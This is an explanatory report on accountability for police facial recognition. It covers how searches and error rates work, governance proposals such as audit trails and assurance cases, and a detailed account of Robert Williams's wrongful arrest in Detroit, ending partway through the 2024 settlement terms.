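# Accountability by design for facial recognition: responsibility, audit trails and assurance cases

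## How does facial recognition work, and where can it go wrong?

Facial recognition is software that compares pictures of faces and estimates whether two of them show the same person. Work on it goes back to the 1960s. Most people now encounter it when they unlock a phone or walk through an airport passport gate. Police forces use it to identify people in crime footage and to look for wanted people in crowds, where a false match can lead officers to question or arrest the wrong person. Some governance proposals therefore ask for accountability by design, meaning that a named person answers for every step in building and using the system, every step leaves a record, and someone explains in writing why the system is safe and fair. These demands are hard to judge without knowing what the steps are.

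Facial recognition software has two different uses. Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares a face with a single stored face, as when a phone checks for its owner. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares a face with many others to find the closest, as when police search a collection of thousands. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a public guide from the Home office, Britain's interior ministry, classes police use as identification. Identification is harder because every extra face in the collection is another chance of a wrong match.

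### One search, step by step

A search starts with a probe image, the picture of the unknown face. A computer stores this picture as a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each point, and the software must first find the face in the grid. *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (Leslie, 2020) describes how programmers learned to do this. At first they wrote rules by hand, such as that a face has two symmetrical eyes, but the rules failed when people turned their heads or the light changed. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones instead trained a program on many pictures, some with faces and some without, until it could find faces from simple patterns of light and dark, such as the edge between the eyes and the forehead. The program worked well, but it could not tell one person's face from another's.

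For facial recognition, developers turned to convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of numbers, called kernels, across an image. Each kernel detects one pattern. The first layer might detect edges and dots, the next noses and eyes, and a later one whole facial structures. The kernels begin as random numbers. Developers run the network on a vast number of labelled pictures, measure the error each time, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce it. If few of the pictures show people from a particular group, little of this adjustment is based on their faces.

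The result is a list of numbers that describes the face. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, calls this list a numerical template. The system compares it with the template of every face in the gallery, the set of known faces, and gives each comparison a similarity score. Police call the gallery a watchlist when the search is live. The system discards every face that scores below a threshold its users have chosen, and a person looks at the remaining faces.

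The early steps can fail before any comparison takes place. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, of the search software behind the Police National Database, the shared police store of custody photographs. The testers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 images. The right person came first in 3,510 searches and second in two, and in the remaining one the software could not extract a usable face. For 28 images the first result looked odd, so the testers marked the eyes manually and ran the search again. Sometimes the software had not found the eyes, and sometimes a small face in the background had caused a false match.

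That is an excellent result, but it came from good photographs, with faces in focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes. It may not hold for a frame from a shop's ceiling camera. The laboratory warns that scores can shift with image quality, and that users may therefore need to adjust the threshold.

### Live and retrospective use

Police use retrospective facial recognition after an event to help identify someone in a stored image. According to the *Police use of facial recognition* guide, every police force in England and Wales does this, with thousands of searches a month. Investigators collect footage from security cameras, phones or doorbells and send a still to a trained operator, who uses software to compare it with custody photographs. The software returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. The operator decides whether any of them is the person in the still, and an investigating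 officer then makes further checks.

Users can run such a search with no threshold, in which case it always returns a list of faces. If the person in the footage has never been in custody, every face on the list belongs to someone else. The software gives no warning of this, so whoever reads the list has to decide whether any of the faces match.

Live facial recognition scans passers-by in real time. Police mount cameras on a parked van or a lamppost, put up signs, and load a watchlist for the operation. When a face scores above the threshold for similarity to a watchlist picture, officers nearby get an alert showing both pictures. They decide whether the pictures match and whether to approach the person. The system blurs everyone else's faces and deletes their biometric data immediately. At least 13 police forces have used live facial recognition. In another version, an officer photographs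 someone in the street and searches with a phone app.

Mistakes in a live search mostly affect passers-by, whom an officer may stop. In a retrospective search, the National Physical Laboratory identifies the people in the gallery as those at risk. Someone with an old custody photograph can become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with, even if they never went near a camera.

### Two error rates and one threshold

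Testers describe accuracy with two numbers. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that correctly return them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that wrongly return a match. Because the two rates cover different groups of people, neither can replace the other, and a single "accuracy" figure usually hides one of them.

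Both kinds of error depend on the threshold. Raising it makes the system flag fewer strangers but miss more of the people police are looking for. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows this trade-off. Testers replayed video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff, where 401 volunteers had walked past the cameras among the ordinary crowd a total of nearly 4,000 times. The watchlist held about 180,000 faces, far more than police load in practice, so the testers also estimated the false positive rate for a list of 18,000.

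| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate, 180,000 faces | Estimate for 18,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | below 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 removed all 48 false alerts but also lost about eleven hits in every hundred. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to miss someone compared with wrongly stopping someone, which no test can determine. The percentages also call for some caution because they are based on small numbers. For example, the rate at threshold 55 comes from seven false alerts triggered by three volunteers.

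The retrospective software shows the same pattern on a different scale. At a threshold of 0.90 it found 91.9% of the people in the gallery with no false positives. At 0.70 it found 99.8%, and almost a third of the searches for people outside the gallery returned somebody. (Each algorithm has its own scale of scores, so a 0.90 from one product tells nobody anything about a 0.90 from another.)

The estimates in the last column of the table rest on some simple mathematics, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets out in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022). Let *f* be the chance that one comparison between two different people scores above the threshold, and let *N* be the number of faces in the gallery. A search for someone outside the gallery goes right only if all *N* comparisons stay below the threshold, so:

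false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* ≈ *N* × *f*, when *f* is very small.

When an algorithm compares a face with each image in the gallery separately, a gallery ten times as large gives about ten times as many false matches. One false alert per 5,700 people scanned against a gallery of 18,000 means roughly one error in every hundred million comparisons, so an algorithm can be extremely good at telling two faces apart and still produce false alerts daily. NIST found that a significant minority of algorithms search differently, and some of these hold the false positive rate steady as the gallery grows.

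The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) advises police in England and Wales that false alerts should stay at or below 1 in 1,000 people in most live operations. It also explains that missed matches are much harder to measure, because police can count alerts but not the wanted people who walked by without setting one off. The only way to measure misses is to "seed" the crowd by putting known people, such as police staff, on a special watchlist and having them walk past the camera.

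### Why the same system can be mostly right or mostly wrong

An officer who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right, but neither rate measures this. That likelihood depends on who is in the crowd. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera, the false positive rate is 0.02% and the true positive rate is 90%. The system will wrongly flag about 10 people. If 20 wanted people are in the crowd, it will also correctly flag about 18, so nearly two in three of the 28 alerts will be right. Now suppose only 2 wanted people pass. With the same software and threshold, the system will still wrongly flag about 10 people but correctly flag only about 2, so about five in six alerts will be wrong. An alert is as likely to be right as wrong when about 11 of the 50,000 people are wanted.

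When the thing you are looking for is rare enough, even a small error rate produces far more false matches than true ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

The example's rates are close to what laboratories have measured. The *Police use of facial recognition* guide cites a 2023 test in which the algorithm that London's Metropolitan Police uses found 89% of the people on the watchlist and wrongly flagged at most 1 person in 6,000. The force's street records look much better. On 23 July 2026, at Oxford Circus, the cameras scanned an estimated 50,465 faces, almost exactly the number in the example, against a watchlist of 18,100. The force's public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists 12 alerts for that day. Officers confirmed 11 as correct, judged the other correct without confirming it, and recorded no false ones. Part of the difference may come from the threshold.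 POST gives 0.6 as the setting in some police live systems, and the log shows 0.64 throughout. A stricter setting would cut false alerts, but it would also miss more wanted people, and the log doesn't record those misses.

A trial at London railway stations suggests that the base-rate problem also arises in practice. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones. That is a false alert for about 0.0003% of faces, the same rate the Metropolitan Police gave for its own scans of more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. But false alerts made up 100% of alerts at the stations, compared with only 0.56% in the Metropolitan Police's 2025 records,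 which the local news site SE Londoner examined.

One alert is very little evidence, and the count cannot show whether the cameras missed wanted people or none came through the stations. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

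These figures also show how easily a "false alert rate" can mislead. False alerts are nearly always a tiny share of everyone scanned, but they can make up anywhere from 0% to 100% of alerts. Both measures are legitimate, so anyone quoting one should give the denominator.

### Where errors enter

The search itself is only the middle of the story. Developers, buyers and police officers make choices long before it and after it, and different people answer for them. An error can enter at any of these stages, and each has at least one typical kind:

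- Data capture: poor light, blur or a turned head leaves too little detail in the picture.
- Dataset building: developers collect too few faces from some groups.
- Training: developers choose a method that suits some faces better than others. Leslie gives the case of a Hewlett-Packard webcam that, in a 2009 video, followed a lighter-skinned shop worker's face and stayed still for a darker-skinned colleague's.
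- Testing: testers use clear photographs, though police will search with grainy ones.
- Purchase: a force relies on published test scores without checking the product on its own kind of images.
- Watchlist: a person stays on the list after police have stopped looking for them.
- Threshold: staff carry a setting over from another product, where the same number meant something else.
- Deployment: conditions at the site cut the hit rate. In the National Physical Laboratory test it ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus.
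- Human review: an operator accepts a lookalike because the software ranked it first.
- Action: officers trust the alert over better evidence. SE Londoner reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes although he showed them several identity documents.
- Later review: a force counts its alerts and arrests, and never learns how many wanted people walked past.

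## What does accountability by design ask for?

Suppose police stop the wrong person after a false alert. The developer, the tester, whoever set the threshold and the officer who made the stop may each have done their job reasonably well, and each can blame another. Accountability by design would settle who is responsible for what before anyone switches the system on. Leslie applies the idea to facial recognition in the conclusion of a 2020 explainer on bias from The Alan Turing Institute.

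### A chain of people and four measures

Leslie wants to require a "continuous chain of human responsibility", in which people answer for what happens at every stage, from planning and data capture through development to use. The chain includes those who collect the large sets of face images on which developers train their networks.

Vendors and buyers have the same duties and must cooperate to meet them. This matters because police forces mostly buy their software. If responsibility began with the purchase, nobody accountable could explain which faces the software was trained on. The vendor must also remain responsible after the sale, or it could ignore a police force that reused a match threshold from another product.

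The burden of proof falls on the system's builders and users, who must be able to show that their practices were responsible, safe and fair and that its outputs are justifiable. A person stopped by mistake would not have to prove a fault in software they have never seen.

Leslie then lists four measures but does not explain what each would mean for a police force or a company. Most of this follows from the steps of a search.

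The public should get clear information about which technology is in use, how its makers developed it and how its users apply it. A police force could provide much of this in a public deployment log like the Metropolitan Police's. But the vendor, not the force, knows where the training pictures came from and which groups they show, so the vendor would have to publish that part.

In process-based governance, an organisation decides in advance which steps a project must go through, who carries out each one, and what they must produce to show that they did it. A police force might have to write down why it needs facial recognition, test the product on its own footage, and get a named officer to approve the threshold. A vendor would do something similar for collecting pictures, training and testing. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), a workbook series,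 teaches public bodies to work this way.

An activity log records single events, such as one search. An auditability trail, or audit trail, is the whole set of records that lets someone reconstruct what happened. Leslie wants organisations to gather their logs into process logs or the documents of an assurance case, and to report the contents to the public and outside auditors. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. For each search, a police force would keep the probe image, the operator's name, the threshold, the candidate list and the decision. The vendor would keep records of its data, training runs, tests and software versions. An auditor needs both sets because if false alerts double in a month, the cause might be a new watchlist or a software update, and the force's records alone may not show which.

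Finally, the people a result affects, or their advocates, should get an explanation in plain language. An officer could tell a man on the street that the software rated his face as similar to a certain picture, that the score passed the threshold, and that a colleague compared the two pictures and agreed. The vendor may find it impossible to say in ordinary words why two particular faces scored 0.66. The explanation would then cover the procedure but not the reason for the score. It also reaches only people who know that a search took place, and someone whose old custody photograph came third on a candidate list may never find out.

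### Where the idea came from

The phrase appears a year earlier in Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for public bodies. The UK government published it in June 2019 as part of its guide to using AI, according to the University of Southampton's *Using AI in the public sector* (2019). Leslie starts from two problems. The first is that nobody can hold a statistical model accountable for a decision as they could a person. The second is that so many people help to build and run these systems (managers, data buyers, engineers, policy experts, front-line staff) that it is hard to say who should answer for the harm a system does.

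Leslie's solution, accountability by design, is to build every AI system so that it meets two requirements from start to finish, answerability and auditability. Answerability means that an identifiable person must explain and justify a decision that the system supported, in words a non-specialist can follow. Auditability means that builders and users must keep records that let outsiders check the data, the design and the running system, so that they can hold that person accountable.

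The guide also ranks work done before launch above work done after it. A team should assess the effects on people when it first frames the problem, again before launch, and at intervals once the system is running. It should publish the assessment before launch and consult the public before each later review. Leslie calls the work after launch remedial accountability and treats it as a necessary fallback. This order makes sense for preventing harm, but someone whom police have already stopped can rely only on remedial accountability.

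Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, drew finer distinctions. They wrote the framework as a proposal for the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. Under the goal of accountability they list several properties, three of which matter most here:

- Traceability: people document every stage of the data's life, from collection to the system's retirement, in a form that others can get at and understand.
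- Answerability: a human chain of responsibility makes clear who is accountable for an outcome.
- Auditability: designers and users can demonstrate that they acted responsibly and that the outcomes are justifiable.

If a picture were still on a watchlist months after it should have been removed, traceability would mean that there is a record of the day it was added, answerability would mean that a named officer is responsible for it, and auditability would mean that an inspector can check whether that officer had a good reason to keep it there.

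The framework's method has three stages: reflect, act and justify. A team first chooses its goals, then does the work while keeping a process log of who did what and when, and finally argues that this evidence supports its claims. Leslie and colleagues call justification a "relational process", because a developer's claims aren't established until regulators, buyers and others have had a chance to challenge them. They imagine a team that claims the people affected approved a design, when it had only posted them the plans, given them a week to object, and counted silence as consent. Even an accurate log of those steps would be weak support for the claim.

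They also accept that people working on a project with a justifiable need for secrecy may put clear internal roles and responsible governance ahead of transparency. A police force could claim this need more easily than most public bodies. If it did, the public would lose much of the information they are promised in the 2020 explainer, and would have to rely on whoever is allowed to inspect the project.

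The case for audit trails also appears outside Leslie's work, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The paper argued that ethics principles are not binding and that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer has followed them. It recommended that developers make claims others can check. For example, a false positive rate at a stated threshold and gallery size is easier to test than a claim that the system is fair.

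Brundage and colleagues define an audit trail as a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and possibly in its design and testing too. They compare it to the flight recorders on commercial aircraft, which capture several types of data every second. In older safety-critical industries the trail also links documents, so an inspector can follow a safety requirement to the part of the design that meets it, and then to the test that checked it. In 2020 AI had no standards for audit trails, so Brundage and colleagues asked standards bodies to write them with academics and industry, and to publish them free of charge.

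The aircraft comparison works only up to a point. A plane crash is obvious, and investigators then retrieve the flight recorder. But when a facial recognition system misses a wanted person who walks past a camera, nobody has a reason to check the log.

The wording has spread to other official guidance. The UK Statistics Authority tells researchers who use machine learning to ensure "accountability by design", establish a continuous chain of human responsibility, document all roles and actions, and audit their models regularly. It also warns them to find out what a ready-made model was built for before using it on something else, which is good advice for police buyers too. This guidance is evidence that the idea is popular in British public bodies, but not that it works. The Authority also writes that everyone involved in creating a system has "a degree of responsibility". That is probably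 true, but it is a poor rule for assigning blame, because if thirty people each have a degree of responsibility for a wrongful stop, the person who was stopped still doesn't know whom to ask.

### Accountable to whom?

People use "accountable" to describe either a property of a system or a relation between people, where one has to answer to another. The proposal leans towards the first meaning, in which a system with named roles, full logs and a written safety case is accountable in the way that a car with seat belts is safer.

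Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, treats accountability as basically a relation with four parts: someone gives an account, to someone else, of some state of affairs, by some standard. If the account falls short, a sanction may follow. A system can have accountability as a property without this relation. For example, a police force could meet every design requirement by keeping perfect logs that no outsider ever reads.

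An institution can also be accountable to the wrong people. Lechterman cites a finding by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders and critics are both right because they are describing different relations. The same could easily happen with facial recognition. A police unit might report every alert and arrest to its commanders while a man it held for half an hour gets no answer from anyone.

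Almeida, Shmarko and Lomas (2021), in *The ethics of facial recognition technologies, surveillance, and accountability*, define accountability as an obligation to explain, justify and take responsibility for actions. Among ten questions for lawmakers, developers and users, they ask how everyone can get access to a process for complaints and challenges. They see data protection regulators as part of the answer. A regulator has more money and better lawyers than most individuals, and those with enforcement powers can issue fines and orders faster than a court, but these advantages help only if the regulator acts. Almeida and colleagues report that in 2020 British members of parliament complained about their regulator's performance and an Irish court allowed a legal challenge over delays.

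By this standard, the four measures are incomplete, because none of them names a body that must receive the account or a penalty for a bad one. Leslie's explainer comes closest in a separate group of demands on privacy and notice, which calls for disclosure rules that support due process and recourse for people who are harmed. Brundage and colleagues are more direct about the limits of their own proposals, writing that the ability to verify developers' claims would not be enough by itself, because some important claims cannot be verified and because governments and standards organisations are needed to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

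The chain of responsibility has some support from philosophy. Lechterman describes the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's argument that a person can be accountable without being to blame, as people are for their subordinates, their pets or the machines they own. On that view, it is fair to name a manager in advance to answer for faults, even ones the manager did not cause, provided everyone understands that blame is a separate question.

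Accountability has another limit that better enforcement would not remove. Lechterman argues that accountability mainly checks conduct against standards and cannot supply them. An auditor can use the audit trail to confirm that a force ran its cameras at a setting of 0.64, as its policy required, but not to determine whether 0.64 is the right setting. Lechterman still thinks formal accounts are worth having while people disagree about the standards, because such accounts help to expose and discourage the worst conduct.

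### Whether to use it at all

The chain and the four measures assume that police will use facial recognition. In Leslie's explainer they are a "second, remedial task", necessary because harmful practices already exist. The first task is to decide whether anyone should build or use these systems, given what they might do over decades to privacy, protest and ordinary life in public. Leslie wants the affected communities to take part in that decision, and thinks the question is still open. Companies have suspended sales and cities have passed bans. In Portland, Oregon, a chain of petrol station shops scanned customers' faces at night and unlocked the door only for those not on its watchlist, until the city's ban forced it to wind the system down.

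Leslie cites Luke Stark, who compares facial recognition to plutonium because of its racial harms and wants it heavily restricted, and Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, who want it banned. For those who want a ban, more procedure would not solve the problem, because much of the harm they fear comes from systems that work. If a government can identify everyone at a demonstration, better records of how it did so will not make people less afraid to attend. Procedure might even make things worse if it lets a harmful tool seem respectable. Leslie makes a similar point about existing ethical guidance, which concentrates on whether a given use is effective, proportionate and necessary, and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. That focus can entrench the assumption that some use is legitimate.

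This argument is stronger against cameras that scan whole crowds than against a search for one suspect in one piece of footage, where far fewer people lose their anonymity. Police will also go on searching until a ban passes, and it would be odd not to log those searches.

Asress Gikay, a lecturer in law at Brunel University of London, takes the opposite side and argues in *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) for changing the rules step by step. Lawmakers would make rules for policing alone, rely on existing law where they can, prefer flexible rules to rigid statutes, and act on evidence of actual harm. Gikay thinks existing law already provides a good deal of protection. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found, under ordinary equality law, that South Wales Police had not done everything reasonable to make sure its software was free of racial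 or gender bias.

*Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) makes the main objection to a ban, which is that bans and moratoria prevent anyone from gathering the evidence that good regulation needs, including evidence about bias. If Britain had adopted one, police would have missed years of experience, more than 900 arrests of wanted people in a single year, and two independent tests of the software's fairness across different groups.

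This argument has some merit. Laboratory tests can measure error rates without anyone being stopped in the street, but they can't show what officers do after an alert. Early results were also much worse than recent ones. Gikay discusses a review by the researchers Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of six Metropolitan Police deployments between 2016 and 2019. The software produced 42 matches, and officers stopped 22 people, 14 of whom had been misidentified. By 2025, well under 1% of the force's alerts were false. If the technology had been banned in 2019, people would have kept judging it by the early figures, although the software might have improved anyway.

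Gikay's reading of those figures is harder to accept. Critics quote a success rate of 19%, or eight correct matches out of 42. Gikay replies that an alert does no real damage if staff dismiss it at once, so the stops are what count, and that finding eight wanted people among the 22 people stopped is a good result. The first point seems right, but the second gives little attention to the 14 people whom police stopped by mistake.

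The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. Gikay wants proof of actual harm before lawmakers impose major limits, which means that some people must suffer the harm first. The harms that worry Leslie most, such as people staying at home instead of joining a march, would hardly show up in police records. The objection about evidence also works better against a permanent ban than against a pause, because a pause would only delay the gathering of evidence. Gikay's 2023 article describes one British proposal as a moratorium until Parliament passes a comprehensive law.

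Gikay nonetheless supports accountability. The 2023 article calls for national rules on watchlists and for limits on where, when and in what circumstances police may use live cameras. Gikay's 2026 consultation response adds independent approval for certain deployments, an oversight body that would set and enforce standards, and a single place for people to complain and seek redress. These proposals would let someone outside the force demand an account and act on it, which is part of what the four measures lack. Step-by-step regulation also needs good records more than a ban would, because a regulator who tightens the rules only when harm appears will learn of a wrongful stop only if somebody recorded it or complained.

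## Who is responsible at each stage, from data capture to arrest?

A police search may involve a camera owner, two police agencies, several software companies and a dozen people who never meet. The person closest to the harm often did not make the decision that caused it. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum called the difficulty of assigning blame among so many people "the problem of many hands".

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Moss, Nissenbaum and colleagues revisited the problem of many hands. In 1996, responsibility was already hard to assign because no one person made all of a company's decisions, separate teams wrote different parts of a program, programs relied on other programs, and the hardware itself could be at fault. Machine learning adds people who define the task, collect the data, choose a model and test it. Developers also often start from a network that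 another company has trained, which is itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues still think engineers can trace harms from these systems to their source, though it is hard.

They describe two other excuses that suit facial recognition. First, developers can treat errors as "bugs" that nobody can avoid, which is partly true of statistical software. If a vendor promises at most one false alert per 6,000 faces, it can say that any particular false alert falls within that rate. Second, people can blame the computer itself.

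### Putting a name to each stage

The table applies the chain of responsibility to a search of stored pictures and lists the records that would let someone check each decision. The last column gives the usual position, which varies from place to place.

| Stage | Who decides | Record the decision should leave | Who outside the organisation can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting training pictures | Vendor, or whoever supplied the pictures | Source, date, permission, groups shown | Usually nobody |
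| Training | Vendor's engineers | Data, method, software version | Nobody, unless a contract lets the buyer inspect |
| Testing | Vendor or independent laboratory | Test pictures, threshold, gallery size, both error rates | Everyone, if the laboratory publishes |
| Purchase and set-up | Police chief or buying officer | Reason for buying, trial on the force's own pictures, settings | Police board or elected officials, in outline |
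| Building the gallery | Agency that holds the pictures | Why each picture is there and when it must go | A regulator, but rarely the person pictured |
| Choosing the probe image | Investigator, then examiner | Original picture, any edits, quality | Prosecutor and defence, if there is a charge |
| Search and comparison | Examiner | Full candidate list, scores, reasons for each choice and rejection | Defence, often only after a fight in court |
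| Second check | Another examiner and a supervisor | What each of them saw and concluded | Defence, often only after a fight in court |
| Investigation | Detective | Evidence for and against the match from other sources | Prosecutor |
| Line-up | Officer who does not know which person is the suspect | Recording, and how confident the witness was | Prosecutor and defence |
| Warrant and arrest | Supervisor, prosecutor, magistrate | The request, with the search records attached | Magistrate, and later the arrested person |
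| Later review | Audit unit or inspector | Mistakes found and what changed | Police board, sometimes the public |

The early stages are the hardest for outsiders to see, although a mistake there can affect every later search.

Naming a responsible person at each stage can put the blame on someone who had little control over what went wrong. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the people who built it. An officer at the end of the chain is easy to name, especially if they have signed a form.

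Contracts and laws can place responsibility above the individual officer. A police force can refuse to buy software unless the vendor discloses its training data, reports every update and pays for harm caused by its faults. A law can make the agency liable for how its officers use the software. As Cooper and colleagues note, accountability does not require blame, so the person held accountable can be someone with the money to compensate, the knowledge to explain or the rank to change things, such as the official who bought the system.

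This is a good reply, but it depends on somebody writing those contracts and laws. In the South Wales case, for example, the vendor kept its training data secret on commercial grounds. A reasonable test is whether the person named for a stage had both the information to spot a fault there and the power to stop it. If they lacked either, someone further up the chain should be named instead.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

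In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had nothing to do with. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, describes the case in *Williams v. City of Detroit* as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false facial recognition match. His lawsuit produced an unusually full record. Some of it comes from sworn testimony, and some from Williams's lawyers and the expert they hired. The city settled before trial, so no court decided the disputed parts.

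On 2 October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The cameras filmed him from above in poor light, and a baseball cap shaded his face. A salesperson had spoken to him face to face for about 25 seconds in a well-lit part of the shop, according to ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), but detectives took no statements from anyone who was there. The shop's security firm gave police five videos and three stills.

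Michael King, a biometrics researcher and Williams's expert witness, estimated that the still police used had 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes (*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, 2023). That is about a tenth of the figure in the National Physical Laboratory's test of British police search software. Vendors had told King that false matches become much more likely below 35 pixels.

**The request.** Police did nothing with the video for five months. On 8 March 2019 a detective sent stills from it to the department's Crime Intelligence Unit, where an employee forwarded them to the Michigan State Police. The detective or the employee could have rejected the stills, but the complaint alleges that Detroit had no policy on facial recognition until April 2019, so neither had a rule to apply. The emails and a request form survive.

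The state searched a database of about 49 million images, including arrest photographs and current and expired driving licences. Williams had no criminal convictions and was in the database because of his driving licence.

Jennifer Coulson, a state examiner, took the search request from a shared mailbox, chose one still and cropped other people out of it. Two algorithms, from Rank One and NEC, each returned 243 candidates. A search of an FBI database returned none. Williams was ninth on the Rank One list and did not appear on the NEC list. His picture on the Rank One list came from an expired licence, while a newer licence photograph of him in the same database appeared on neither list.

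King saw these as warnings that the match was doubtful. In the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), her sworn pretrial testimony, Coulson said she had not asked why the FBI search returned no results and had done nothing about Williams's absence from the NEC list. No protocol required her to check whether other photographs of the same person matched. She could see the similarity scores but did not use them.

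Coulson compared the faces by eye and found many similarities, such as nostril shape, facial hair and lip thickness. King argues that a picture this small can show someone's general appearance but not the details that distinguish one person from another.

Whoever chose the system's settings had more control over the risk than Coulson, the examiner who took that day's request. Coulson could have declined to name anyone, but the settings made that less likely. The system apparently had no effective threshold, so it filled its candidate lists however low the scores were. Commercial systems also usually have a filter that rejects poor pictures, which the customer can turn off. A strict filter might have ended the search before anyone looked at a candidate.

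The record of the comparison was also incomplete. In her supplemental report, Coulson rated the picture "poor" and listed eight of thirteen facial features as wholly or partly hidden. But examiners wrote such reports only for comparisons that produced a lead. Coulson could not remember how many candidates she had compared, and no formal report covered any of the other 485 candidates, including the eight that Rank One had ranked above Williams.

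As a second check, the state police sent the lead to a supervisor at noon on 11 March, and it was approved at 12:04. Coulson testified that the reviewer received only the lead report, without the candidate lists or the supplemental report. Two people had therefore formally agreed on the lead, although the reviewer had not seen most of the reasons to doubt it.

**The handover.** Detroit received the same lead report, which was marked in capital letters as neither a positive identification nor grounds for an arrest. The Crime Intelligence Unit passed it on without making its own comparison. Nobody in Detroit contacted Coulson about the report, though anyone there could have asked for the scores or the other candidates.

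**The investigation and line-up.** Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. According to the complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit during the theft, but Bussa never checked where he had been. Bussa tried to arrange a line-up with shop staff, but Shinola did not want to force its employees to appear in court. On 30 July detectives instead showed six photographs to a security contractor, who chose Williams. She had seen the thief only in the video.

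The complaint adds that another detective had told the witness about the facial recognition match, that she compared the photographs with a still she had brought, and that Bussa stood a few feet away. Police did not record the session or her confidence. Either detective could have called off the line-up, since it is supposed to test a witness's memory and she had no memory of the thief.

A real eyewitness might not have helped much. The software had picked Williams from millions of pictures because he resembled the man in the video. Someone who remembers the thief may well choose the lookalike too, so that second "match" is weaker evidence than it seems.

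Bussa wrote the warrant request the same day. He stated that facial recognition "came back with a hit" and that the contractor had identified Williams, but he did not mention that she was not an eyewitness. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, acknowledged this omission at a public meeting in July 2020. The complaint alleges that no supervisor from Bussa's chain of command was in the office, so he got a signature from a sergeant in timekeeping who had no investigative experience. A prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the request without receiving the video. The sergeant, prosecutor and magistrate could each have stopped the case, but all three relied on one detective's summary.

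On 19 September the department adopted a policy that limited facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions. A watch theft would not have qualified. But the policy did not require anyone to review warrants from earlier searches, and the warrant for Williams stayed active.

**The arrest.** On 9 January 2020 officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in custody and slept on concrete in an overcrowded cell. The next day two investigators showed him the still. He held it beside his face and told them it was not him. According to the complaint, they realised the mistake but said they had no authority to release him, and he waited about eight more hours. He left on bond, and prosecutors dropped the charge against him on 23 January.

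### Who answered for it?

At the July 2020 meeting, Craig called the case "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the city's chief lawyer said the city would concede liability. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* reports that the county prosecutor apologised and said the case should never have been issued. According to the complaint, officers later admitted that the computer had got it wrong. So within a few months, people had blamed both the detective and the computer.

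Bussa was only partly a moral crumple zone. Bussa could have checked an alibi, waited for a real witness or let the magistrate know who had made the identification. Bussa also knew that the matching photograph was out of date, because the line-up used the newer one. But Detroit never received the candidate lists or the report that rated the picture "poor", and the complaint alleges that the department gave Bussa no training in facial recognition, line-ups or warrants. The complaint also describes a second case, in which Bussa relied on a facial recognition lead and a line-up to get a warrant for Michael Oliver, whose arms were covered in tattoos although the man in the video had none. Oliver spent three days in custody. The two cases suggest that nobody was supervising Bussa, though they might also suggest that Bussa was careless.

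Williams sued the city, its police chief and Bussa. He did not sue the state police, who chose the picture, ran the search and approved the lead. He also did not sue DataWorks Plus, which supplied the search system, or the companies that developed the algorithms. King had access to the case documents but still had to estimate how those algorithms processed such a small picture, because their designs are proprietary.

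### The 2024 settlement

The city agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. The rest of the agreement is public, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The city did not admit liability, despite what its lawyer had said in 2020. It did accept detailed rules for most of the links that had failed:

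- Searches: police may search only with still images, and only to investigate specified violent crimes or first-degree home invasion. The unit must reject unsuitable pictures.
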